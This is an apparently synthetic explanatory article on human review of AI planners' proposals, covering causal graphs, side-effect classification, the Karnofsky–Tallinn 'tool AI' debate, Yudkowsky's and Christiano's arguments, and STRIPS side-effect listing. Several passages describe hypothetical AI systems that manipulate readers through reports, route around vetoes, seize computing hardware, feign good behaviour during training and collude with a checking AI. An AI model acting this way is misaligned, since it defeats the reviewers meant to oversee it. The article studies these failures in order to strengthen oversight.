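# Reviewing an AI planner's proposals by tracing their predicted consequences

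## How a plan is searched for, traced and reviewed

Reviewing plans by their predicted consequences is a way of keeping an AI system under human control. The system searches for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal and predicts what those actions would bring about. A person reads the prediction and approves or refuses the plan, and the system takes none of the actions until that person approves. This is meant to let people reject a harmful plan before it is carried out. But a plan for anything large has many consequences, and someone has to find the bad ones.

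### World-models and causal graphs

The predictions come from a world-model, the part of a system that predicts what follows from a given state and action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Craik, who in 1943 described intelligence as building an internal model of the world and using it to predict what will happen before acting. Researchers now use the term loosely, as the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes, but they agree that a world-model predicts the next state from a state and an action. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), lists two properties that are important for review. The model has to predict what would happen if a different action were taken, and its user has to be able to feed each predicted state back in to produce a chain of predictions.

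For the first property, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a world-model to predict how things change when somebody intervenes, as well as how observations vary together. Suppose umbrella sales in a town go up whenever the reservoir fills, because rain causes both. A model that had learned only this pattern from the town's records would wrongly predict that handing out umbrellas fills the reservoir.

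A world-model can represent the world as pixels, as lists of numbers inside a neural network, or as symbols. Symbols are the easiest for a person to follow. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) deals mainly with models that predict video, but it also describes symbolic ones, which predict changes in the relations between objects or in causal processes. In planning research, a fluent is a statement about the world that actions can make true or false, such as "the north well is dry". An extracted model is a world-model recovered from a trained network, or learned from data, in a form people can read and query.

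A causal graph is one such form. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. A causal pathway is a chain of causes and effects from an action to an outcome.

Take an invented town that wants more drinking water. Its graph has eight variables and ten arrows:

- Well pumping affects the drinking-water supply and the groundwater level.
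- Reservoir storage affects the drinking-water supply and the flow of the river below the dam.
- Pipe leakage affects the drinking-water supply and also the groundwater level, because leaked water soaks into the ground.
- The groundwater level affects the farm harvest, and so does the river flow.
- The drinking-water supply affects house building, since the town permits new houses only when it can supply them.
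- House building affects the farm harvest, because the houses go up on fields.

### Searching for a plan

A searched plan is a sequence of actions that an algorithm finds by looking through many candidates for one predicted to reach a goal. The algorithm can search forward from the starting state or backward from the goal.

Forward search starts from the present. *Regression Planning* (2007), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC), represents the possible states of the world as points, the permitted actions as links between them, and a plan as a path from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. For the town, the algorithm tries every action available in today's state, uses the world-model to predict each result, and then tries every action again from each predicted state. Ten actions give 1,000 possible three-step sequences, so programmers add rules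 that eliminate candidates early. For example, the delivery robot in UBC's *Planning* considers a trip to the coffee shop only if somebody wants coffee.

Backward search starts from the goal and looks for what would have to be true just before it. A textbook section also titled *Regression Planning* uses the coffee robot again. To hold coffee, the robot must pick it up, and to pick it up, it must be in the shop, so being in the shop becomes the new subgoal. *Goal Regression* traces the idea back at least to Aristotle and describes it as the way people generally plan. In the town's graph, three arrows lead into the drinking-water supply, so the algorithm looks for actions that increase pumping or storage, or reduce leakage.

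Backward search looks for actions that could have achieved the current subgoal "instead of considering all consequences of actions from the initial state", as the TDDD48 online textbook explains. This saves computation, but the algorithm can return a sound plan without having worked out most of what the plan would do. To review the plan, someone has to trace the remaining consequences forward separately.

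The search finds three plans for the town: sink two new wells, raise the dam wall, or repair the leaking mains. All three deliver the water, and the town's stated goal gives no reason to choose one over the others.

### Sorting the effects

The wells increase pumping, and arrows lead on from pumping to the drinking-water supply, the groundwater level, house building and the harvest. These five variables are the decision's descendants, and the reviewer needs to trace only them. The other three of the eight variables can be set aside because a decision cannot influence a variable unless a directed path leads from the decision to it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states this result for causal models in general.

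Some of these changes are means, the steps by which the plan works. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a visual test of the graph: a variable can be a means only if it lies on a directed path from the decision to whatever the agent is trying to obtain. Pumping passes this test, but the groundwater level fails because no arrows lead from it to the water supply. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches the same requirement for intention, because an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it get what it is trying to obtain. A variable that passes the test could be a means, but whether it is one also depends on the strengths of the arrows.

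A follow-on effect results from achieving the goal, not from the means used to achieve it. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda on AI alignment, propose roughly this definition and use a house as their example. The family's better circumstances follow from having the house, however the builder built it. In the town, the new houses are a follow-on effect of the water.

A side effect is any change, beyond the stated goal, that results from carrying out a plan. This is close to the informal definition in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), and a formal version exists for symbolic planners. Side effects may be harmless. Taken literally, the definition also covers means and follow-on effects, since the town asked for neither pumping nor houses. It helps a reviewer to set those two groups aside and see what remains.

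| Plan | Means | Follow-on effects | Remaining side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink two wells | More pumping | More houses; smaller harvest, because houses take fields | Lower groundwater; smaller harvest, because farm wells yield less |
| Raise the dam wall | More water in the reservoir | More houses; smaller harvest, because houses take fields | Less river flow; smaller harvest, because farmers can irrigate less |
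| Repair the mains | Less leakage | More houses; smaller harvest, because houses take fields | Slightly lower groundwater, because leaks no longer top it up; slightly smaller harvest |

The harvest appears twice in every row, so a reviewer needs the pathways and cannot work from a list of affected variables alone. The town can avoid most of the loss in the last column by repairing pipes, but the loss to new houses occurs under any plan that delivers the water.

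The sorting also depends on the goal. *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022) uses the medical sense of the term to argue that a side effect can exist only once the purpose is known. If the town had asked for more houses, the extra water would count as a means instead.

An effect's column doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Taylor et al. point out that a badly designed house may later collapse, which is an unwanted follow-on effect, while spending money on materials is acceptable even though it is not a follow-on effect. *Low impact*, an article on AI systems that avoid large side effects, describes an AI that has to paint all cars pink. It might use paint containing self-replicating machines, and their spread would also follow from the cars being pink. Penalising every effect equally doesn't solve the problem. Taylor et al. describe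 a system that builds the house and then keeps the owner out of it, because an empty house changes the world less. A person has to judge each effect individually, so the number of effects matters.

### How much there is to read

The town's graph is tiny. In a larger graph where each event has four direct effects, a reviewer who follows every chain for five steps must read 4⁵ = 1,024 chains. At a minute per chain, one plan takes about 17 hours and three plans take about 51. A sixth step raises the count to 4,096 chains, or about 68 hours for a single plan. Chains often rejoin, as they do at the harvest, so a reviewer could save time by reading variable by variable, but would then not see the pathways by which effects arise.

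A trace also has no natural stopping point. *Low impact* observes that every event has some effect on every later event, so that even the twitch of a thumb moves atoms on the far side of the galaxy by an immeasurably small amount. In a sufficiently detailed model, everything later is a descendant of every action, so a complete trace would be useless even to a reader with unlimited time. Someone has to prune or summarise it.

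Pruning drops chains that fall below some size or probability, or that run past some date. This can remove small effects even when their sum is large. If a hundred chains each reduce the harvest by 0.05 percent, together they reduce it by 5 percent, but a threshold of 0.1 percent removes all hundred from the report. A twenty-year horizon leaves out the salt water that reaches the new wells in year thirty. Dropping whatever the model cannot foresee in detail also raises an ethical problem. *Low impact* asks whether it would be acceptable to release a poison so long as nobody knew who would be hurt. Pruning during the search also hides alternatives. If a rule makes the algorithm ignore water prices, the reviewer never learns that a small price rise might have made all three plans unnecessary.

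Summarising keeps the effects but merges them. "Harvest down 2 percent" is true whether fifty equal farms each lose a little or one of them loses everything. Gains and losses can also cancel, so that 300 farm jobs lost and 300 building jobs gained become "employment unchanged".

As a partial remedy, *Low impact* suggests alerting the operators to all large impacts in order of size, so that they miss nothing large in the ordinary sense of the word. This seems sensible, but the problem then becomes how to measure size. The ruined farm comes near the top of the list only if the measure treats one household's ruin as large, and *Low impact* accepts that deciding which changes matter is a question of values.

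### The four conditions

What the reviewer finally receives is a consequence report, meaning the plan together with its predicted effects. For review to stop a harmful effect, four conditions must hold: the effect must be represented in the model, reported, noticed and vetoed. Each presupposes the one before, so their probabilities multiply (the upright bar stands for "given that"):

P(stopped) = P(represented) × P(reported | represented) × P(noticed | reported) × P(vetoed | noticed)

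With invented values:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

The formula was devised for this reference and is not a published estimate. Its values only illustrate how the losses add up. Each stage fails at most three times in ten, yet more than half of the harmful effects get through. Flawless reviewers would catch at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the harmful effects, because the other 28 percent never reach them.

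The wells example shows how each condition can fail. Suppose springs feed the real river, so lower groundwater means less flow. The town's graph has no arrow from groundwater to river, so a reviewer who relies on the rule about directed paths will wrongly conclude that the wells do not affect the river. Klassen and colleagues describe this kind of error, where the model rules out a real effect, and a more basic one, where the model cannot represent the effect at all.

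A report may omit an effect that is in the model because of pruning or summarising, or because nobody designed the report to include it. Taylor et al. discuss alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion to train a system to produce an action together with a report that helps an overseer evaluate it. For example, a system that writes stories might list the works it borrowed from. They doubt that anyone yet knows what kind of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence its designers had not thought of.

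The reviewer then has to notice the problem. Taylor et al. argue that even a reviewer cleverer than the system may fail to, because some bad actions, such as plagiarism, are easier to carry out than to detect. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself, makes noticing less likely still. A reviewer who does notice that farm wells will fail may approve the plan anyway because the council wants the water by summer. Rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without an examination that could have led to refusal, can bring the chances of noticing and of refusing close to zero together. Records of permission prompts, and experiments in which people check agents' plans, are relevant to both factors.

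The product leaves out harms that a reviewer catches from local knowledge. An engineer who has walked along the river and seen the springs can refuse the wells even though the report does not mention the river. Klassen and colleagues make this point about planners that offer people several plans to choose from, and add that people may not always be able to put in the effort that choosing takes. The 0.45 is therefore the chance of catching the harm by the intended route, and local knowledge can only increase the overall chance.

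### Whole plans, single actions and vetoes

So far the reviewer has seen the whole plan at once. *Safe plan identification and verification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes this arrangement, in which the system generates a plan and the user asks a series of questions to establish that it is acceptable. The alternative is for the system to ask for approval before each action. Suppose the town's plan had ten wells, each lowering the groundwater by 20 centimetres, and that farm wells run dry once it has fallen by a metre and a half. A reviewer of the whole plan sees that the groundwater will fall by two metres. If the reviewer approves the wells one at a time, each request looks modest, but the eighth well leaves the farms without water.

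A reviewer who approves one action at a time can measure the groundwater after the third well, whereas one who approves a whole plan must rely on the prediction for every step. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment problems, describes a compromise in which the system flags the steps that depart from plans people have already accepted, and the user checks those. This saves reading, but it lets the system influence what the user looks at. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists two difficulties with querying users: deciding what to ask first and not manipulating the person who answers.

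Vetoing a plan removes one candidate but doesn't correct the goal behind it, so the search continues with the same goal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the next candidate will probably resemble the first, since whatever made the first score well probably holds for similar plans too. Its example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. When its programmers penalise giving people heroin, it switches to cocaine, and after further prohibitions it considers paying humans to administer the drug. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* likewise says that the forbidden behaviour was probably one that the objective rated highly. In the town, if reviewers veto two wells, the planner might next propose a single deeper well just outside the boundary that draws on the same groundwater.

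The argument depends on the planner having many options. If there are only three plans, a veto leaves two. With many options, the planner can keep proposing replacements, and the review has to stop each harmful one. If every replacement is as harmful as the last, and the review has an independent 45 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping three in a row is about 9 percent.

The town can correct the goal by specifying what was wrong with the plan, for instance by asking for more water with groundwater no more than half a metre lower. This protects groundwater, but the next plan may take the water from the river instead. A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that sensible developers would build anything of the form "maximise this, except by the following bad methods", because the form looks hopeless from the start. But for some harms, the town has no other remedy. Having more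 water leads to new houses being built on fields, so vetoes can save the fields only by refusing every plan that works. A town that wants both the water and the fields has to include the fields in the goal.

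## The debate over an AI that only proposes plans

Google Maps proposes a route, and the driver either follows it or asks for another. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason about any subject, could work in the same way. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of such systems and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who shared the institute's worries, questioned the idea in a phone call and several weeks of emails, and the two published their discussion (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

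### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky wrote his "Google Maps AGI" as a few lines of pseudocode, an outline of a program that leaves the hard parts as named functions. It runs as follows:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. For the town that wants more drinking water, outcomes with more water score higher. Karnofsky assumed that this step needs only a person's ordinary ability to understand what a speaker wants.
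2. `prediction_function` takes one possible action and a fixed set of data, too large for anyone to read, and returns the predicted outcome. A loop repeats this for every possible action.
3. The program scores each outcome and keeps the action with the highest score so far. One action remains when the loop ends.
4. `report` shows the user that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

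Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn also named `prediction_function`.

In a 2012 essay, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in part, Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. This last step is supposed to make the tool safe. The tool is not instructed to maximise anything through its summary, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to deceive. If more data would help, the tool would suggest collecting it, with reasons, and a person would decide.

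This design leaves side effects out of the score, but they are still part of the predicted outcome. The wells get a high score because they supply water, even though they are also predicted to lower the groundwater. The town learns about the drop if `prediction_function` represents it and `report` displays it, and can then add a constraint and run the search again. The proposal therefore depends heavily on these two functions, each of which Karnofsky described in one sentence, and on a reader he assumed to be competent.

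Tallinn's objections mostly concerned harms that would never appear in a consequence report. He argued that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a powerful system given a very hard question might seize computing hardware to answer it. Karnofsky replied that he meant a program that only runs data through the hardware it already has. Tallinn also said someone could easily attach a loop that keeps querying the predictor and carries out whatever scores best. His example was a program that asks which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He worried more about a greedy or malicious owner, and thought the system would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks by other people. The two men largely agreed on this point, since review can't protect against an owner who skips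 it.

Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed about how much the system would know. Tallinn suspected that it was either safe only because it fell short of people at something crucial, such as predicting other people, or much more general than Karnofsky was picturing. Both possibilities create a problem for a reviewer, because a model that cannot predict people will miss effects that depend on how they react, such as farmers selling up when their wells fail, while one that can predict people can also predict the reviewer. Karnofsky rejected the choice between these two options, writing that even a far cleverer system might be unable to predict individuals precisely, just as people cannot predict exactly what an insect will do.

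### Yudkowsky's four unexplained components

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered the essay in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He objected that the English description made such a system sound nearly finished, though he did not say the system was a bad idea. It had four components that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to find good plans without trying every action, and one to explain the chosen plan. He called these components "magical", meaning only that their workings were unexplained.

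The pseudocode avoids the planning problem by looping over all possible actions, which no computer could finish doing for plans of many steps. Yudkowsky pointed out that a real route planner would use something like A*, a search method that tries the most promising routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance left. Faster variants give that estimate more weight and guarantee only that the route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest route's length, so the planner's output depends on its algorithm as well as its goal.

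Yudkowsky's other example was Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. When he wrote, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position, although anyone can work out what a given sequence of moves does.

A planner that uses approximate search can still report accurately, since it can describe a second-best plan as faithfully as the best one. Approximate search affects the veto more, because a council that dislikes the wells may approve them in the belief that no gentler plan exists, when the search merely failed to find one. The cube is also an awkward example for a sceptic about review, because a solution that took decades of work to find can be checked in a minute.

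Yudkowsky's examples for the explaining component are stronger. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of continuations, ending in positions the program scored with a rule tuned on millions of games. Or suppose a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. The claim fits in one sentence, but no human can confirm by reading it that the protein will fold into the necessary shape.

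In the chess example, any summary short enough to read omits nearly all the lines of play, while in the protein example the reader has the whole claim but cannot judge it. How far either problem applies depends on the plan. Justifying a plan over all others requires addressing every rejected candidate, but explaining what it would do requires addressing only that plan. The town can therefore judge what repairing the mains would do without knowing why the planner preferred it. This separation fails in chess, because what a move leads to depends on how the opponent answers, and it fails for plans to which rivals or markets will respond. Chemists could test the claim about the protein by making a little of it and measuring its shape, so the objection that reviewers cannot judge such a claim holds in full only where no small, safe test is available.

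Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's belief that most software makes suggestions to people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mixture without their owners' approval. In his view, programmers usually leave the human out because consulting one is too burdensome or adds too little. This suggests that people who use review will be under pressure to drop it wherever decisions are frequent or fast, though it doesn't show that review fails. Yudkowsky conceded that he had tried to work out exactly what a human's approval of a suggestion achieves and had made little progress.

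### Reports that manipulate their reader

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that an obvious fix, making understandability part of the score so that the planner prefers plans people can follow, creates a new problem. To score an explanation by the understanding it produces, the program has to model the reader, predict the effect of each possible explanation, and choose among them on that basis. This removes Karnofsky's reason for not expecting deception, which was that nothing in the program used the report to maximise anything.

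Yudkowsky took his illustration from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks the system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and that its report is 99.999 percent reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost and make the prediction of an early death accurate.

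Scoring answers for accuracy permits this one because giving the answer makes it true. If the program instead scores answers only by how good the final outcome is, it may tell the user something false that leads to an outcome it counts as good. If it scores them by the user's happiness, it will tend towards persuading the user to take drugs. In all these cases the harm comes from giving the user the answer, so a report that covers only the consequences of the proposed plan leaves it out. The user can't be relied on to notice the problem either, because the program chose its words for their effect on the user.

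A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* found an ambiguity in the pseudocode. `prediction_function` might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program displays that action. On the first reading, the patient's despair never enters the calculation, while on the second, the program can select an answer based on what people will do after reading it. A designer who wants an honest report should insist on the first reading and keep the reader's reaction out of the score. This removes one route to manipulation, but developers bring the reader's reaction back in if they later train the system on which reports people approve.

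A planner can propose harmful plans that reviewers would approve without intending to deceive them, and a more thorough search makes this more likely. Suppose that one harmful plan in 10,000 looks excellent to reviewers. A planner that considers fifty harmful plans will probably find none of these. One that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred, and if it ranks plans by predicted approval, it will put those hundred near the top.

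A later comment on Yudkowsky's post, signed Eli, sketches a design meant to avoid these traps. It combines a model of the user's preferences, a parser that turns requests into goals and asks follow-up questions, a simulator that generates hundreds or even millions of plans that reach the goal and plays them out, and a user interface. The preference model ranks the plans by how much the user would like them. Eli had begun to write "how likely the human is to approve them", but changed it after realising that this would favour deceptive plans. The interface lets the user explore how a plan unfolds over any period and explains it in very simple terms, if necessary by writing textbooks on whole fields that the AI has invented. It also points out the consequences that the user would probably dislike most.

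That last feature improves on listing effects by size, because a small effect that the user would hate comes first. But the human model both ranks the plans and picks the warnings. If it has not learned that the townspeople care about their river, it will give a high rank to a plan that drains the river and also fail to flag the damage, so the two safeguards fail together. Eli recognised this and suggested, as a partial remedy, that teams of people spend a great deal of time exploring the simulations.

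Eli's comment also acknowledges the design's other weaknesses. If the AI is working against its user, the interface gives it ample opportunity to deceive. The search for plans might produce a component that pursues goals of its own. Users might also see every consequence of a plan and still not recognise that one of them is morally terrible, so Eli advises preferring reversible plans. Eli claims only that the design would be feasible once people had solved four hard problems that a better interface does not solve: searching for plans without creating such a component, handling moral uncertainty, building very accurate models of human preferences, and preventing the planner from exploiting those models' blind spots.

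### Can anyone check a decisive plan?

The argument sharpened in 2022 with Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Item 30 concerns what he calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

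In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that because people cannot carry out a pivotal act today, an AI's plan for one must use something that the AI has worked out and they don't know, at the very least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. People therefore cannot work out all the results of the plan from their own knowledge. They could fully understand an AI's plans in advance only if it were much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that no decisive plan is one that people can check.

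The argument does not show that people cannot learn what they did not already know. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it. Requiring a reviewer to know "all the results" is also too high a standard, since nobody knows every effect of repairing a water main. The reviewer only needs to know whether any effect is bad enough to justify refusal. These replies are weaker for more powerful plans, because a single overlooked effect could cause a catastrophe.

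Other items in the list are meant to close the gap. According to item 31, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive. The example in item 36 is showing people of the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws unknown to them. They could find out what it does by switching one on, but the equivalent test for a pivotal act is carrying out the plan.

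Item 30 is therefore an objection to the idea that reviewers would notice a plan's relevant effects, and it applies only to very powerful plans that can't be tested on a small scale. It largely assumes that the AI represents those effects, since the difficulty arises because the AI knows more than the reviewers. Item 31 is an objection to the idea that the AI would report the effects honestly. A world-model that people can read might help against a deceptive report, but it wouldn't make an honest report that nobody can follow any easier to understand.

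Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that verifying something is much easier than generating it in virtually every field of research and development. He included contributions to alignment research among the things an AI might propose. People can examine a research idea for months, test parts of it and discard it, which they can't do with a single irreversible operation. So the disagreement is partly about whether the world needs pivotal acts, a concept Christiano said he disliked.

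### Whether judging is easier than producing

When pressed for examples, Christiano gave several from fields he knew. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important paper without being able to write one. Physicists needed far more effort to come up with general relativity than to check that it explains the phenomena. It is easier to tell whether a GPU works than to build it. Judging software is also easier than writing it, if the judge can use the software and gets clear explanations and good tests.

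That proviso matters for plans because in most of these examples the judge can run the finished thing or compare it with observations, while someone reviewing a plan before anyone acts has only the prediction and perhaps a trial of some part. Expert readers can also miss an error for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Reviewers may not know what to ask, either. Someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app can see that it works, but may never think to ask whether the code has security holes.

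The app shows that "judging" a plan covers two tasks, one much harder than the other. Checking that a plan reaches its goal means confirming one result, while checking that it does no serious harm means ruling out every seriously harmful result. Computer science has a precise counterpart in the class of problems called NP, where anyone who has a solution can quickly show that it works, even if finding it took a very long time. A harmful side effect is like such a solution, because an engineer who has traced the pathway from the wells through the springs to the river can show it to the council in a minute. No single pathway can show that a plan is harmless. Similarly, most researchers doubt that there is always a short proof when an NP problem has no solution. Christiano's examples mainly support the easier task of checking that a plan reaches its goal, while the four conditions concern the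 harder task of ruling out serious harm.

Judging a plan can also be easier than producing it and still take too much work. Suppose judging takes one hundredth of the effort of producing. A plan that people would need 1,000 hours to devise would then take 10 hours to judge, but one that would need 10 million hours would take 100,000, which is about fifty years of full-time work for one person.

Critics of Christiano's examples also objected that ordinary engineers are not trying to fool their customers. Fraud and espionage may be as hard to detect as they are to commit. Christiano accepted that someone could build hardware that only looks useful, but expected this to be much harder than building useful hardware. He added that if somebody else correctly argues that the hardware is a fake, recognising that the argument is right is easier than making the fake. This seems right in many cases.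 The reviewer then doesn't have to find the flaw alone, but somebody or something must be able to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, saw this question as central to his differences with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he guessed that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. Christiano's published claim is only that verification is easier than generation, so the guess may overstate his position. Wentworth wrote that if he believed verification was generally easy, handing alignment research over to AI systems would make complete sense to him. One response was that people live contentedly with refrigerators whose flaws they never noticed, and that this is a problem only if someone could more easily have made a better one. That attitude is sensible for refrigerators, whose hidden flaws seldom do much damage, but it is a poor guide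 to plans that could do a great deal of damage.

Reviewers have the advantage, often overlooked in this debate, that they don't need to be able to judge every possible plan. No general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can easily write programs that obviously do. Similarly, a town could reject any plan that lacks a justification its engineers can follow, even if they have found nothing wrong with it. This would make them far more likely to notice a problem, but it would also rule out every good plan that is too complicated to justify. In item 30, Yudkowsky in effect claims that the plans lost this way include all the decisive ones. Christiano's reply implies that enough useful plans would remain.

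### A supervisor that shares the planner's knowledge

Christiano wants to give reviewers an assistant that improves along with the planner, to help them judge plans that are too hard to judge unaided. He described a simple version to Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, who doubted that it would work. In this version, one neural network has two outputs, a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that answers questions about their effects. For example, if asked what will happen to a room's temperature when someone turns on a certain machine, the supervisor might give a 30 percent chance that it falls and a 70 percent chance that it stays the same. A person questions the supervisor before scoring the planner's proposal. The person also scores the supervisor's answers after probing them and comparing them with alternatives, and training adjusts the network to improve both sets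 of scores.

Both outputs draw on the same internal knowledge and the same data. If the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor receives the result too. In the version Christiano usually has in mind, the person scores each action before seeing its result, so consulting the calculator has to look like a good idea in advance.

Alfour imagined a case in which the supervisor and its human users become good at judging plans that reach one day ahead. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that will turn out badly in the long run. The supervisor and users see nothing wrong and approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability without the supervisor gaining it too. Alfour suggested that the planner might pick up new techniques by trying things out in the real world, and Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same trials.

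This is a good answer to item 30 as Yudkowsky stated it. The item depends on the AI having knowledge that its reviewers lack, and here the reviewers can question a system with access to that knowledge. Christiano wants the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the beliefs the planner implicitly relies on. That would improve both reporting and noticing for any kind of plan, but it wouldn't improve representation. If the network doesn't represent the fact that springs feed the river, both outputs have the same gap, whereas a separately built model might have caught the error.

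The weak point is the supervisor's training. Christiano argued that the supervisor could always get a decent score by reporting what the planner believes, and that training would lead it to do something else only if that scored better. But a person decides the score, so a false answer scores better when people find it more convincing than the truth. The problem with Viliam_Bur's patient then returns in the supervisor's answers. Christiano told Alfour that his own work concentrated on this failure, in which the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor does not use that understanding in its answers. His group's thought experiment about the SmartVault, an AI that guards a diamond, isolates the same problem.

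Christiano also raised the possibility that the network behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Questioning the supervisor would then help little. In item 35 of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky describes an AI that checks another's designs and lets a dangerous one through in return for a share of the gains. A planner and a supervisor that are parts of one network would hardly need such a bargain.

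Alfour still worried that the planner would gradually become part of a larger system by keeping notes, using outside tools or building a successor. The original network's beliefs would then matter less, and a supervisor that reported them perfectly could still miss what the larger system was going to do. Christiano replied that building a successor is an action whose consequences reviewers can ask about, as with any other action, and that Alfour had deferred the difficulty without saying where it arises. But the reviewers will get a useful answer only if the network can predict how its successor will behave.

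A later exchange about delegating alignment research to AI, which took up a question from Yudkowsky, returned to the scoring problem. One proposal is that AI agents gain most of their ability from tasks whose results are easy to check, and developers then fine-tune them on tasks whose results are hard to check. The proposal's defender thought the disagreement with another participant was mainly about this fine-tuning stage. Fine-tuning here depends on human scores for work that people find hard to judge, so an agent can improve its scores by producing work that merely looks good.

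## Listing side effects in a learned planning model

When people score a system's reports, training can favour reports that merely please them. A program that uses a fixed rule to list effects from the world-model avoids this, because nobody scores the list. If the world-model consists of fluents, the program can simply compare the state before the plan with the predicted state after it and list every difference. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues worked out this rule for symbolic planners in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), along with ways to search for plans with fewer side effects.

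Klassen and colleagues wrote their paper with learned models in mind. Designers usually build a symbolic model by hand for one task and leave out whatever is irrelevant to it, so there are few side effects to list. A model learned from data might cover much more of the world. But Klassen and colleagues say they handcrafted the worlds they tested to include the relevant fluents. Their results therefore show what a list can do once somebody has a good model, and recovering one from a neural network is a separate problem.

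### Comparing the first and last states

STRIPS is a standard notation for planning problems. A STRIPS problem has four parts: the set F of all fluents, the set I of fluents that are true at the start, the set A of actions, and the set G of fluents that the goal requires. A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and every other fluent is false. Each action a has a list of preconditions Pre(a), a list Add(a) of fluents it makes true, and a list Del(a) of fluents it makes false. If all the preconditions hold in state s, the next state is

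δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

In other words, the action removes the fluents on its delete list and then adds those on its add list. Everything else stays as it was. For a whole plan π, δ(I, π) stands for the state after the last action. Klassen and colleagues define two kinds of entry on the list:

- f is a side effect of π if f ∈ δ(I, π), f ∉ I and f ∉ G. The plan made f true, and the goal did not ask for it.
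- ¬f ("not f") is a side effect of π if f ∈ I and f ∉ δ(I, π). The plan made f false.

In their main example, a truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A small version has four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3, with the truck in cell 0 and the factory in cell 3. Driving into a cell leaves oil on it. The first action, driving from cell 0 to cell 1, looks like this:

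- Precondition: truck at 0
- Add: truck at 1, oil on 1
- Delete: truck at 0

Two more actions of the same form take the truck to the factory. The first state is {truck at 0} and the last is {truck at 3, oil on 1, oil on 2, oil on 3}, so five fluents differ. Excluding "truck at 3", which was the goal, leaves four side effects: the three oily cells and the truck's absence from its starting place.

This list includes every lasting change within the model, but it doesn't show that the oil matters more than the empty parking space. Its length also depends on how somebody wrote the model. If the model had a fluent "cell 1 is clean" as well as "oil on cell 1", each spill would count twice.

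The comparison also misses anything the plan undoes. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (2021), Klassen and McIlraith describe a shopping trip during which the house door stays open until the shopper comes home and locks it. The door is the same in the first and last states, although anyone could have walked in between them. They suggest comparing every state with the first one and adding up the differences, so that a door left open for ten steps counts ten times. A reviewer could use the same comparison to make a second list, of temporary changes.

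Classical planning assumes that only the planner's actions change the state, so any difference from the initial state is an effect of the plan. Outside classical planning, other things can change the state too, so the program should compare the predicted state after the plan with the predicted state without it. For example, if a town council plans new wells during a drought, the groundwater will fall even if the wells aren't built. If the program compared the predicted level with today's, it would attribute the whole drop to the wells.

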